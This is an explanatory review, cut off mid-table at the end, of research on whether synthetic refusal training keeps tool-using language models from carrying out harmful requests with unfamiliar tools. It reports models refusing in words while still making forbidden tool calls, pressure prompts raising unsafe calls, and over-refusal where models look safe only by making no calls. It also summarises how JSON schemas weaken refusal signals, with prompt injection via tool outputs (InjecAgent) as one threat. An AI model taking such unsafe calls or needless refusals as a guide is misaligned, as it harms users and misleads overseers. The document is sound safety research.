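# Can fine-tuning on synthetic refusal data make language models safe with tools and APIs they have never seen?

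## What is synthetic refusal data for tool use, and what would count as generalisation?

A large language model only produces text. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a payment or a file deletion, that other software can run when the model outputs a request. Engineers also call such a function an API (application programming interface). Once a model has tools, a harmful request can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text. For example, a model that helps a harasser write an insulting message can also send it if it has an email tool.

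One way to teach a model to refuse is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Writing enough examples by hand is too expensive, so researchers have other language models write them. Synthetic refusal data is a collection of these generated examples in which tools are available, something harmful is going on, and the model is trained to respond with a refusal. Each collection covers a finite list of tools. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 86, and *ToolSafety* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 2,441. Deployed models are given tools outside the list all the time, because anyone can write a new one in minutes. Whether the refusals carry over to those tools depends on what the model learned from the examples and on what "new" means.

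### From tool schema to tool call

A model finds out about a tool by reading a description of it. This description is the tool schema: structured text, usually in JSON (a common notation for nested data), that gives the tool's name, its purpose and its arguments. A schema for a simple email tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
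  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

Software around the model pastes the schemas into the prompt ahead of the user's words. In the set-up that *Notation Matters* (2026) describes, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) holds the tools, an explanation of their format and a template for the shape of a call. If the user then asks to tell Ana that the meeting has moved, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments:

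```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "ana@example.com", "body": "The meeting moves to 3 pm."}}
```

A program outside the model reads the call, runs the function and adds the output to the model's context. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer. The full record of one task, from the request through the calls and outputs to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

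The model only reads and writes tokens (word fragments) and never contacts the email server itself. A refusal is a different sequence of tokens in place of the call. An unseen tool, meaning one whose schema appears nowhere in the safety training data, is therefore unfamiliar text in the prompt. It may not be very unfamiliar, because a tool missing from the refusal examples can still appear in the ordinary tool-use data the same model was trained on.

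### The decision and the training loss

Zhang and colleagues write down what the model should learn as a function:

F : (x, T) → {execute, refuse}

Here x is an instruction in ordinary language and T = {t₁, …, tₙ} is the set of available tools. A good F executes benign instructions and refuses harmful ones. The formula is useful mainly because it includes T, since whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the tools available. For example, "Clear out the shared folder" is routine if the only tool archives files, but may be seriously harmful if the tool deletes them for the whole company.

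The formula F gives the same output whether a model declines because the action would be harmful (a safety refusal) or because no suitable tool is available (a capability refusal). F also takes the request only once, at the start, which is enough for direct harm, where the user asks for something harmful. In indirect harm, the user's request is benign and the harm comes from a tool's output, as when someone asks for an inspiring quotation and the quotation service returns abuse. To cover such cases, the function also needs the history h of calls and outputs so far, F(x, T, h), and the model has to apply it again at every step.

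Supervised fine-tuning approximates F by imitation. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, fits on one line:

L(θ) = − Σ₍ₓ,T,y₎∈D Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, T, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

D is the dataset, θ is the model's weights, and y is the target response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a tool call for a benign one. Training makes each token of y more probable given everything before it. The sum includes only the response tokens, so the model takes the request and the schemas as input but isn't trained to predict them. In longer trajectories, the sum usually excludes tool outputs too.

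This affects generalisation because the model needs the schema only as far as it helps to predict y. If every harmful request in the data contains a threat, the model can learn to refuse just by spotting threats. Its refusals should then carry over to new tools rather well, but fail on requests like the shared-folder one, where the harm lies in what the tool does. If instead the email tool appears only in harmful examples, the model can rely on the name `send_email`, and it ends up refusing honest emails while complying with harassment through any other channel. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, so we can't tell from a low loss which rule the model has learned.

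### How researchers make the data

Groups differ in the details but follow broadly the same steps, starting with the choice of tools. Xie and colleagues pooled 10,088 tools from three public tool-use datasets and kept those whose inputs (any open text field, for example) or outputs could carry harmful content, which excluded a currency converter. Zhang and colleagues first tried RapidAPI Hub, an online marketplace of APIs, but abandoned it because many descriptions were missing, some services did not work, and most only fetched data. They instead wrote simulated tools, including ones that change files or send messages, with several versions of each, such as four different search engines for web search.

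A language model then writes a harmful request that fits the tools. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the format of one tool and three topics drawn at random from 16 kinds of harm, and had it write a request on whichever topic suited the tool best. Zhang and colleagues instead began with a pattern of misuse, a chain of one to five abstract actions (search for content, edit it, post it), and then filled each action with a concrete tool. A chain of N actions with M tools for each can be filled in M^N ways, so three actions with four tools each give 64 variants of one scheme. They also required the request to include every argument the tools need. Otherwise a model could decline because an address was missing, and the data would teach a capability refusal labelled as a safety refusal.

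Zhang and colleagues then took their refusals from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that already declined most requests of this sort, so training on their data teaches other models to refuse as Haiku does. Xie and colleagues asked for a reason along with the reply. For indirect harm, they had GPT-4o invent a harmful tool output in answer to a normal request, and placed the refusal after that output.

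Xie and colleagues generated 14,068 examples, of which 9,979 passed an automatic check. The rejected examples they read by hand were mostly requests that posed no real danger or statements of bad intent that contained no request. Zhang and colleagues checked the meaning of each instruction, applying a stricter test to the supposedly benign ones. They then ran the instructions through Mistral Large, a model that almost never refused, to find those that failed for lack of information. Three annotators read 100 of the finished instructions, and a majority approved 93 of them.

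These filters catch wrong labels but do much less to prevent repetitive requests, which can teach a model to refuse a template rather than recognise harm. Xie and colleagues report that in ToolAlign, an earlier training set, 1,354 of 2,000 harmful requests followed one template with the word "Additionally" in the middle.

The last step is to mix the refusals with benign examples, in which the right response is a tool call. Zhang and colleagues generated most of their benign examples from the same action chains as the harmful ones, and added borderline cases such as legitimate security testing. This pairing is probably the recipe's best protection against the `send_email` shortcut, because when a tool appears in both harmful and benign examples, its name no longer predicts whether the model should refuse. Xie and colleagues mixed about 14,000 safety examples into 200,000 ordinary tool-use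 examples, some of which came from the same public collections as their tools.

### The benchmarks

Four test sets come up repeatedly in this literature, three for safety and one for competence.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, that cover 11 categories of harm and use 104 simulated tools. Each task has a benign counterpart, and models are scored on both whether they refuse and how much of the task they complete.

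*ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) has 440 samples covering six hazards, including malicious requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tools with misleading names. It tests direct harm with 55 "malicious queries" and indirect harm with 55 cases of "harmful feedback".

ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, is about accidents, where the user means well but the model may do damage while trying to help. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as using a language model both to simulate the tools and to grade the outcome.

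*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model calls functions correctly, by parsing each call into a syntax tree and checking its structure. The tasks include single, parallel and multi-step calls, and some where the model should make no call.

### Ways in which a test can be new

If a model's refusal examples all concern an email tool and harassment, in single-step tasks, a test can differ from that training in at least six ways.

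- The same tool has a rewritten schema. `send_email` becomes `dispatch_message` and the description has new wording, while the function underneath stays identical.
- Another tool has the same function, such as a second email provider with different argument names.
- The tool does something that no training tool did. It issues invoices, or it unlocks doors.
- The tool is familiar and the category of harm is new: the email goes to a stranger and asks for bank details.
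- The task takes more steps, so that the harm is spread over a search, a file edit and a message, each of which looks ordinary.
- The user asks for something harmless and the harm comes in through a tool's output.

A rewritten schema is the easiest of these for a person to handle, but it can mislead a model. Ye and colleagues tested a similar change by swapping the names of some tools while keeping their functions and parameters the same. The 11 models they tested then chose the wrong tool 94.5% of the time on average, while human testers never did. The experiment measured tool choice, not refusal, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, it shows that names can influence a model more than the rest of a schema does, so renaming a tool could also change whether a model refuses to use it.

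In published work, the test data usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. A cross-benchmark test trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another that other people built. This can change the tools, the harms and the number of steps together, and researchers seldom measure how far the tools overlap. Who or what wrote the requests often changes too. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, found that language models produced low-quality, unrealistic tasks, and wrote all of theirs by hand. In a held-out-tool test, the experimenter withholds some tools from the safety training, tests on them, and keeps everything else equal. A drop in refusals can then be attributed to the unfamiliar tools, whereas in a cross-benchmark test it could come from any of the differences between the datasets.

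Papers most often conflate two changes, a new tool and a new harm. Their presence or absence gives four cases, shown here for a model trained on refusals to send harassing emails.

| | Harassment (seen harm) | Fraud (unseen harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool (seen) | Send a colleague forty insulting emails | Email customers in the name of their bank and ask for passwords |
| Invoicing tool (unseen) | Send a colleague forty invoices with insults as line items | Invoice a customer for work that nobody did |

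Comparing the two cells in the harassment column isolates the effect of the tool, and comparing the two in the email row isolates the effect of the harm. A study that compares harassment by email with fraud by invoice changes both the tool and the harm, so it cannot separate their effects.

The table is hard to fill, though, because tools and harms are correlated. Invoicing tools lend themselves to fraud, for example, but few real users would think of using them for harassment. A clean experiment has to include some of these unlikely combinations, and their oddness may lead a model to refuse the request or to fail to recognise the harm.

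### The generalisation gap, and what to report beside it

For harmful requests, the generalisation gap is

G = R(seen tools) − R(unseen tools),

where R is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. A gap near zero suggests that refusals do not depend on having met the tool. A large positive gap suggests that they do.

The gap alone is not enough, because a model that has stopped calling tools is useless but looks perfectly safe by that measure. We also need the benign call rate, which is the share of benign tasks needing a tool in which the model calls one. The four models below and all their numbers are invented.

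| Invented model | Refusal rate, seen tools | Refusal rate, unseen tools | Gap (points) | Benign call rate, seen tools | Benign call rate, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 87% | 3 | 95% | 93% |
| B | 90% | 55% | 35 | 95% | 94% |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0 | 8% | 7% |
| D | 90% | 96% | −6 | 95% | 40% |

Model A is the result everyone hopes for, while B's refusals are tied to the training tools. C has the best refusal rates of the four but is useless because it hardly calls any tools. D's failure is the one to watch for because it shows up only in the last column. D works normally with the training tools but declines when a schema looks unfamiliar, so its gap is negative and its refusal rate on unseen tools is excellent. The benign call rate therefore has to cover unseen tools too.

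Real metrics have the same problem. *LoopTool* (2025) defines BFCL's irrelevance score, which covers queries that no function fits, as the number of correct non-calls divided by the size of the test set. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that an unresponsive model can do well on this part by accident. Model C would come close to full marks. Task scores are worth having as well, because even a model with a high benign call rate can call the right tool with the wrong arguments.

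Researchers also define refusal differently. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that does not count messages citing missing information or a technical fault as refusals. When Xie and colleagues graded ToolSword, they counted replies that were off the point or merely asked the user for more information, so a model that has become worse at using tools can score as safer under their rules. A model sometimes refuses after several tools have already run, so Andriushchenko and colleagues run their refusal judge over every message in a trajectory. But a refusal rate does not show how much had happened before the model refused.

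A small gap between seen and unseen tools also means little if the model already refused often before the safety training. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models on helpful tool-use data alone, and both already declined about three quarters of ToolSword's malicious queries. The comparison should therefore include refusal rates from before safety training. If, to use invented numbers again, refusals rose from 40% to 90% on seen tools and from 40% to 80% on unseen ones, the gap would be 10 points and four fifths of the gain would have carried over. If refusals on unseen tools had started at 78% instead, the gap would be the same, but almost none of the gain would have carried over.

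Small test sets also make the gap hard to measure. With 55 requests for each set of tools and refusal rates around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 15 points either way (1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 55)), which would hide most gaps of interest. With 176 requests each, the number of harmful AgentHarm tasks on which both training groups tested, the margin falls to about 8 points. This calculation assumes that requests are independent, but AgentHarm has four variants of each base task, so the true margin is wider.

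## Do refusals learned in conversation carry over to tool calls?

If a model's safety training consists only of conversations, every tool is unseen. R(seen tools) is then undefined, and the natural comparison is with how often the model refuses the same requests in chat. This extreme case gives a baseline for the others, because refusal data that includes tools only has to cover what the model doesn't learn from conversations.

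Refusals carry over in part, and how much varies widely between models. Most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models, with and without tools. Developers rarely publish all their safety data, so some of these models may have been trained on refusals that involved tools. Refusals learned only in conversation may therefore carry over less well than the tests suggest. The last study below avoids this uncertainty, at least for the training it adds, by fine-tuning models on plain-text refusals and then counting their tool calls.

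### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave mock tools to six models that were current in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The tools belonged to six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and the harmful requests were mostly for data that the rules of the field protect. Software scored each run twice. It checked whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call, and it checked whether the model's final message refused and kept personal data out. A "GAP" is a run that passes on text and fails on calls:

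GAP(x) = text-safe(x) ∧ ¬call-safe(x)

All six models produced such runs. In five of them the GAP stayed below 10% of runs under every system prompt, while GPT-5.2 reached 21% with a neutral prompt and 28% with one that encouraged tool use. Those figures are low partly because models often did not refuse in words. When GPT-5.2 did refuse in words under the encouraging prompt, it had also attempted a forbidden call in 79.3% of those runs (211 of 266), compared with 7.2% for Claude. A system prompt that stressed authorisation and privacy lowered these rates to between 1.0% (Claude) and 31.3% (DeepSeek V3.2), but 219 cases remained, or about 5% of the runs with that prompt.

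Because the final message comes after the calls, a model can look up records and then decline to pass them on because of what they contain. The benchmark scores this the same as refusing and acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But a single lookup followed by a refusal would leave the same trace. A refusal after a database query still keeps the data from the user, whereas a refusal after a payment comes too late to prevent it.

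Claude's high score with the neutral prompt comes mostly from runs in which it made no tool calls, much like the invented model C above. It avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it made no calls at all in 74%. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

### The same request with and without tools

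A GAP compares a model's words and actions within one run. To test whether a model still refuses a request when it has tools, we need to make the same request with and without them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts form matched triples, which present the same request as plain chat, as an ordinary prompt with tools available, and as a prompt with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the triples are benign, which leaves 384 harmful triples for each model.

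Each field has five tools, and each tool has one rule that defines an unsafe call, for 20 rules in all. One kind of rule flags calls that request protected data, for instance by switching on an option for private health information. Another flags calls that leave a required approval field empty. The rules also flagged 1.4–3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model, so false alarms explain little of the results below.

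The main measure is conditioned divergence. Let T_R be the set of harmful triples in which the model refused the chat version. Then

Δ = |{t ∈ T_R : the model makes an unsafe call in the tool version of t}| / |T_R|.

Δ is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call once tools are available. A model that seldom refuses in chat has a smaller T_R, but this does not by itself raise or lower Δ. Under ordinary prompting, Δ ranged from about 10% to 52%.

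Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it did *not* refuse in chat, compared with 51.9% of those it did refuse. Gupta and colleagues do not report the 62%, but it follows from their other figures. If u is the overall rate of unsafe calls, r the refusal rate in chat, and Δ the rate of unsafe calls on requests refused in chat, the rate on the remaining requests is (u − rΔ)/(1 − r). For Qwen3-14B this is (0.544 − 0.753 × 0.519)/0.247.

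| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat (Δ) | Unsafe calls on the other requests (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals carry over only partly to tool calls. Unsafe calls are about a sixth less frequent in Qwen, and about half as frequent in Llama, on requests that the model refuses in chat. With perfect carry-over, the third column would contain only zeros, and with none it would roughly match the fourth. These reductions may overstate the carry-over, since the requests that a model refuses in chat are probably the more blatant ones.

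Command R looks safest in the table mainly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

The added pressure raised Δ from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but had little or no effect on the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped with all five models, although Qwen still diverged on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

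Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design: the tool versions name the tool to use and the chat versions cannot, so the wording changes along with the presence of tools. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario both with and without naming the tools. Under the neutral prompt, naming them significantly changed the rate of forbidden calls only in GPT-5.2, by 10 points. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the chat and tool results, though the two studies share no models.

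### What happens to the refusal direction

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mainly shaped the text that models write, and that tool calls depend on a partly separate process inside the network. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and stress that their behavioural tests cannot confirm it. Some of their results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because they show that tool calls do respond to safety language. Adding a few sentences about privacy to the system prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, including from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2.

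To get further, researchers have to look inside the models. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, known as its activation. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in this space goes a long way towards explaining refusals in chat models. The recipe for finding it is short. Run a set of harmful and a set of benign chat prompts through the model, and record the activation at the last token before the answer begins. Then average each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

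r̂ = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

This vector r̂ is the refusal direction. For a new prompt with activation h, the dot product h · r̂ measures how strongly the refusal signal is present. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the direction suppressed refusals, and that adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

Gupta and colleagues found r̂ from chat prompts and then measured the signal on the matched prompts with tools. On harmful requests it dropped significantly in four of the five models and stayed about the same in Llama. A weaker signal also went with unsafe behaviour in every model. If we pick one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model. (This probability is the AUC, a common measure of how well a number separates two groups. A coin toss would score 50%.)

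Tools could still weaken the refusal signal and lead to unsafe calls independently. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took runs that had led to an unsafe call, replaced the refusal signal with its value from the matching chat prompt, and let the model answer again. If the weak signal were the only cause, this should have eliminated the unsafe calls. It eliminated only 13–34% of them in four models. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

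Most of these reversals happened because the model made no call, which accounted for 87 of the 90 points in Gemma. Only 3–9% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, turned into safe ones, and 80–96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts but to have little effect on how it fills in the arguments. This may be because the direction was found in chat, where there are no arguments to fill in.

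Refusing an openly harmful request means making no call, so suppressing the call isn't a failure in itself. But a stronger refusal signal also suppresses benign calls. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, they also lost 87–90% of the benign calls. Smaller increases worked better. In Mistral, a mild increase cut the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign calls.

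The chosen direction may also be the wrong one in some models. Erasing it lowered chat refusals in Command R (from 68% to 33%), Mistral and Llama, as expected, but *raised* them in Qwen and Gemma, so in those two models it can't simply represent refusal. Command R's direction was the only one to pass a standard check that erasing it leaves the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Command R is therefore the clearest case. Restoring the signal in that model prevented about a third of the unsafe calls, with a wide margin of error because there were so few. A weakened refusal signal is probably part of the reason refusals fail to carry over, but this experiment leaves most of the failure unexplained.

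### How schema formatting weakens refusals

Adding tools changes a prompt in several ways at once, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined these changes separately. The study used 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a collection by Xie and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each into a benign request with as few changes as possible, so that each pair shared the same scenario and tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat, but only 3% with tools and the full agent prompt.

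Pan and colleagues found the refusal direction using chat versions of 70% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, they measured how well the direction separated harmful from benign requests as they added the parts of the agent prompt one by one. The scores are AUCs, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
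| + description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| + instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| + tool schemas (full agent prompt) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full prompt, schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full prompt, schemas kept but filled with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the full prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

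Adding the schemas caused the largest drop in all three models, and the padded chat prompt shows that length alone doesn't explain it. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but they measure from the chat baseline, so their figure includes the effect of the tool-use instructions. Measured from the row above, which excludes that effect, the drop is about 0.10, still the largest in every model.

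The fifth and sixth rows separate a schema's format from its content. For the plain-text version, Pan and colleagues removed the JSON syntax, the nesting, the type declarations and the markers for required fields, and kept the tool's name, its purpose and the meaning of its arguments. The email schema from the previous section would become something like this:

```
send_email(to, body)
 - Send an email from the user's account.
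 - to: recipient's address
 - body: text of the message
```

This change restored about three quarters of the lost separation in Llama and Mistral, and about half in Qwen. The nonsense version did the reverse, keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with invented, pronounceable ones of similar length. That made little difference in either direction, and shifts of a few hundredths are probably noise in a test of about 120 pairs.

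In the nonsense row, the tool has an invented name and a meaningless description, which makes it about as unfamiliar as a tool can be. The refusal direction still separated harmful from benign requests about as well as it did with real tools. So the format of a schema seems to weaken that separation more than the novelty of the tool does. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns activations rather than refusals and the harmful request itself stayed in readable English. It also doesn't cover requests that are harmful only because of what the tool does.

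Part of the fall may come from measuring the signal along a direction found in chat. Such a direction should work better on text that resembles chat, and a flattened schema resembles chat more than JSON does. When Pan and colleagues found a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, it separated the requests with an AUC of 0.834, against 0.740 for the chat direction. About half of the apparent loss in Llama therefore came from a change in the signal's direction. Gupta and colleagues' results on the much larger Llama 70B are consistent with this. The signal along the chat direction did not drop in that model, but the directions found with and without tools had little in common (a cosine similarity of 0.21, where 1 means identical).

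Pan and colleagues also tested whether the formatting effect changes behaviour. They defined a "Schema Direction" as the average change in activation when the same tool is written in JSON instead of plain text. For harmful requests to Llama 8B, this direction pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. They then subtracted the Schema Direction from the model's activations while leaving the JSON prompt unchanged. At moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%, with 7.5% of outputs malformed. At double the strength, harmful calls almost disappeared, but only because 77.5% of outputs were malformed. The result at moderate strength is good evidence that the formatting effect causes some of the harmful calls, at least in this small model.

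### SafeKeep

If JSON interferes with a model's judgement, one remedy is to ask for that judgement in plain text. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeKeep that does this before the agent acts. The same model receives the request, the agent's instructions and plain-text descriptions of the tools, and answers YES if carrying out the request would be unsafe or NO otherwise. If the answer is NO, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its JSON schemas unchanged. If the answer is YES, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal, which the model continues in its own words. SafeKeep requires no training or access to activations.

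They tested it with four models on AgentHarm, using 176 harmful tasks and their 176 benign counterparts. The average refusal rate on the harmful tasks rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. Because any extra check might help, they also ran a version that kept the JSON during the judgement, and its refusal rate was 45.0%. On these averages, the check itself accounted for a little under half of the gain and the plain text for the rest. GPT-5.4-mini, however, refused more often when the check used JSON (66.4%) than when it used plain text (57.4%).

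Pan and colleagues conclude that SafeKeep largely preserves the agent's ability to do its tasks, because accuracy over all 352 tasks rose from 60.9% to 79.6%. But the agent handled fewer benign tasks correctly. Half of the tasks are harmful, and the correct response to those is to refuse, so the share of benign tasks handled correctly is twice the accuracy minus the refusal rate. That share fell from 98% without SafeKeep (2 × 60.9 − 23.8) to 89% with it (2 × 79.6 − 70.6). The same calculation explains the exception, since the JSON check on GPT-5.4-mini handled only about 57% of benign tasks correctly, compared with about 87% for the plain-text check. In many settings, refusing 47 points more of the harmful tasks is still worth losing nine points on benign ones.

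SafeKeep also helped against indirect harm. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool outputs, it cut the average rate of successful attacks from 25.6% to 2.5%. Since the safeguard involves no training, these gains must come from knowledge that the models already had but failed to apply when the tools were presented as JSON. Part of what refusal training with tools has to do may therefore be simply to get a model to use its existing judgement in an unfamiliar format.

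Models that handle images have a similar weakness. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. With tools, every model failed to refuse harmful requests more often, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The failure rate was almost the same with a fake zoom tool that only returned the original image (34.0%) as with a working one (34.2%), so what the tool returned can hardly have been the main cause.

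### Training on plain-text refusals

The most direct test is to train a model on refusals without tools and then give it a tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did this with a tool that fetches a web page. They took 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test set, and paired each with the address of a real page on the topic. The harmful prompt asked the model to fulfil the request using the page, and the benign prompt asked for a summary of the same page. They measured whether the model called the tool, a decision it makes before seeing any of the page.

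Even before the extra training, the models' existing safety training had some effect on whether they called the tool. All seven open-weight models, which had 3 to 12 billion parameters, called it less often for harmful prompts (8–90%) than for benign ones (95–100%). Three commercial models, including GPT-4.1, called it much less often for harmful prompts (21–44%) than for benign ones (93–99%).

Refusal also seems to depend more on what the user wants done than on the topic. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o replace parts of 147 harmful requests with neutral wording. Neutralising the requested action raised the open-weight models' call rate by 19 points on average, while neutralising the topic raised it by 8. This is encouraging for unseen tools, because a model that refused on keywords alone would be easy to mislead. However, the replacements change the vocabulary as well as the meaning, so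 part of the 19-point rise may reflect the change in words rather than the models' grasp of harm.

The seven models still often called the tool while refusing in writing. Of the calls they made in response to harmful prompts, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The rate was zero in Mistral 7B, which rarely called the tool for harmful prompts, and 46.6% in Mistral Nemo. Some of the GAP cases could have an innocent explanation, that the model looked first and then declined, but this doesn't apply here because the models wrote their refusals before the page came back.

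Nawal and colleagues trained on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 benign instructions paired with ordinary answers. None of the harmful requests appeared in the test, and no example contained a tool schema, tool call or tool output. The 80 refusals rotated through just eight short texts. Training made three passes over the 160 examples in batches of eight, or about 60 weight updates.

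| Model | Calls on harmful prompts, before → after | Change (points) | Calls on benign prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | −19.6 | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | −54.8 | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | −61.5 | 100.0% → 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | −36.2 | 100.0% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | +29.4 | 99.3% → 100.0% |
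| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | −44.3 | 100.0% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | −7.8 | 95.3% → 0.0% |

The top three rows show that text refusals can carry over to a tool that the refusal data never mentioned. Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while 95–99% of benign prompts still led to a call, so a general reluctance to use tools can't explain the fall. Training on only 80 stock refusals removed about two thirds of the harmful calls for Hermes and Mistral Nemo. The three models still made the call for 28–51% of harmful prompts.

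The same recipe damaged tool use in the other four models. Llama 3.2 3B lost almost a fifth of its benign calls, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen produced tool-call tokens repeatedly. Granite and Mistral may have stopped because all 160 training answers, including the benign ones, are plain text, so the data contains no examples where a tool call is the right response. Mixing in benign tool calls, as Zhang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do, might prevent this, but the pilot did not try it.

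Another experiment by Nawal and colleagues may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B gained so much less than the other two successes. They found each model's refusal direction from text and pushed the activations along it at the moment of the call decision. Compared with a push in a random direction, this cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The training gains follow the same order, as one would expect if text refusals carry over best where text and tool calls already share internal mechanisms. With three models, though, the orders would match by chance one time in six. In Qwen, the same push increased harmful calls by 12 points.

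In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a safety warning and a more restrictive tool description to the prompt lowered harmful calls by 16.2 points, nearly as much as training did. In Hermes, the same changes lowered harmful calls by 35.8 points, compared with 54.8 from training.

Nawal and colleagues rightly call the training a pilot. They used one recipe and one random seed for each model, so we can't tell how much of the variation between models would recur in a second run. Nearly 300 test prompts are enough to rule out sampling noise as the cause of falls of 20 to 60 points, but not an unlucky seed. Gentler settings might have prevented some of the four failures. The benign test was also narrow, since it included only requests for summaries.

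A larger limit is that the tool only reads web pages, so a call does no damage on its own. A model can also skip the call and still give a harmful answer. Before the extra training, Mistral 7B skipped the call for most harmful prompts, then answered 64.5% of those prompts harmfully from memory. The results after training count calls but do not score the answers. Fetching a web page is also among the most common things that models learn to do with tools, which makes it an easy case of an unseen tool. The study did not test whether training on plain-text refusals would also stop a model from making a payment or deleting a file, or how it would compare with the same amount of training on refusals that involve tools.

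## Does refusal training on one set of tools hold for tools the model has never seen?

Unlike plain-text examples, refusal examples that include tools show a model the format in which it will later have to refuse. But the model may learn to refuse only with the tools in the examples. Published results suggest that this risk is fairly small when the request is openly harmful. Three models trained on one set of tools refused 80–89% of harmful requests on a benchmark with tools that other people had built. In another study, a safeguard trained only on file tasks worked about as well in eight other domains.

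Nobody seems to have run the strict test on ordinary refusal training, which would withhold some tools from training and keep everything else equal. In the closest experiment, caution learned on one set of tools mostly failed to carry over to other tools when the danger lay in what the tool did.

### From a chain of actions to a refusal

The best-documented case is AgentAlign, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues. They began with 42 abstract capabilities, such as searching the web or sending an email. Twenty-two of these concern cryptocurrency or system administration. They gave a language model this list and a taxonomy of harm with 8 categories and 64 subcategories, and asked it which sequences of capabilities could be used to cause each kind of harm. After removing illogical sequences by hand, they had 240 left.

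One of their chains, listed under plagiarism, is to search the web, manage files and create a post. Each step is ordinary, and so is the whole chain until someone gives it a purpose. A language model then writes requests for a version of the chain with concrete tools. For harmful requests, the prompt tells the model to act as a security tester and explains how the chain could do damage. For benign ones, it tells the model to act as a product manager and omits that explanation. The requests below use this chain, but they are invented.

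| Abstract action | Concrete tool | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|---|
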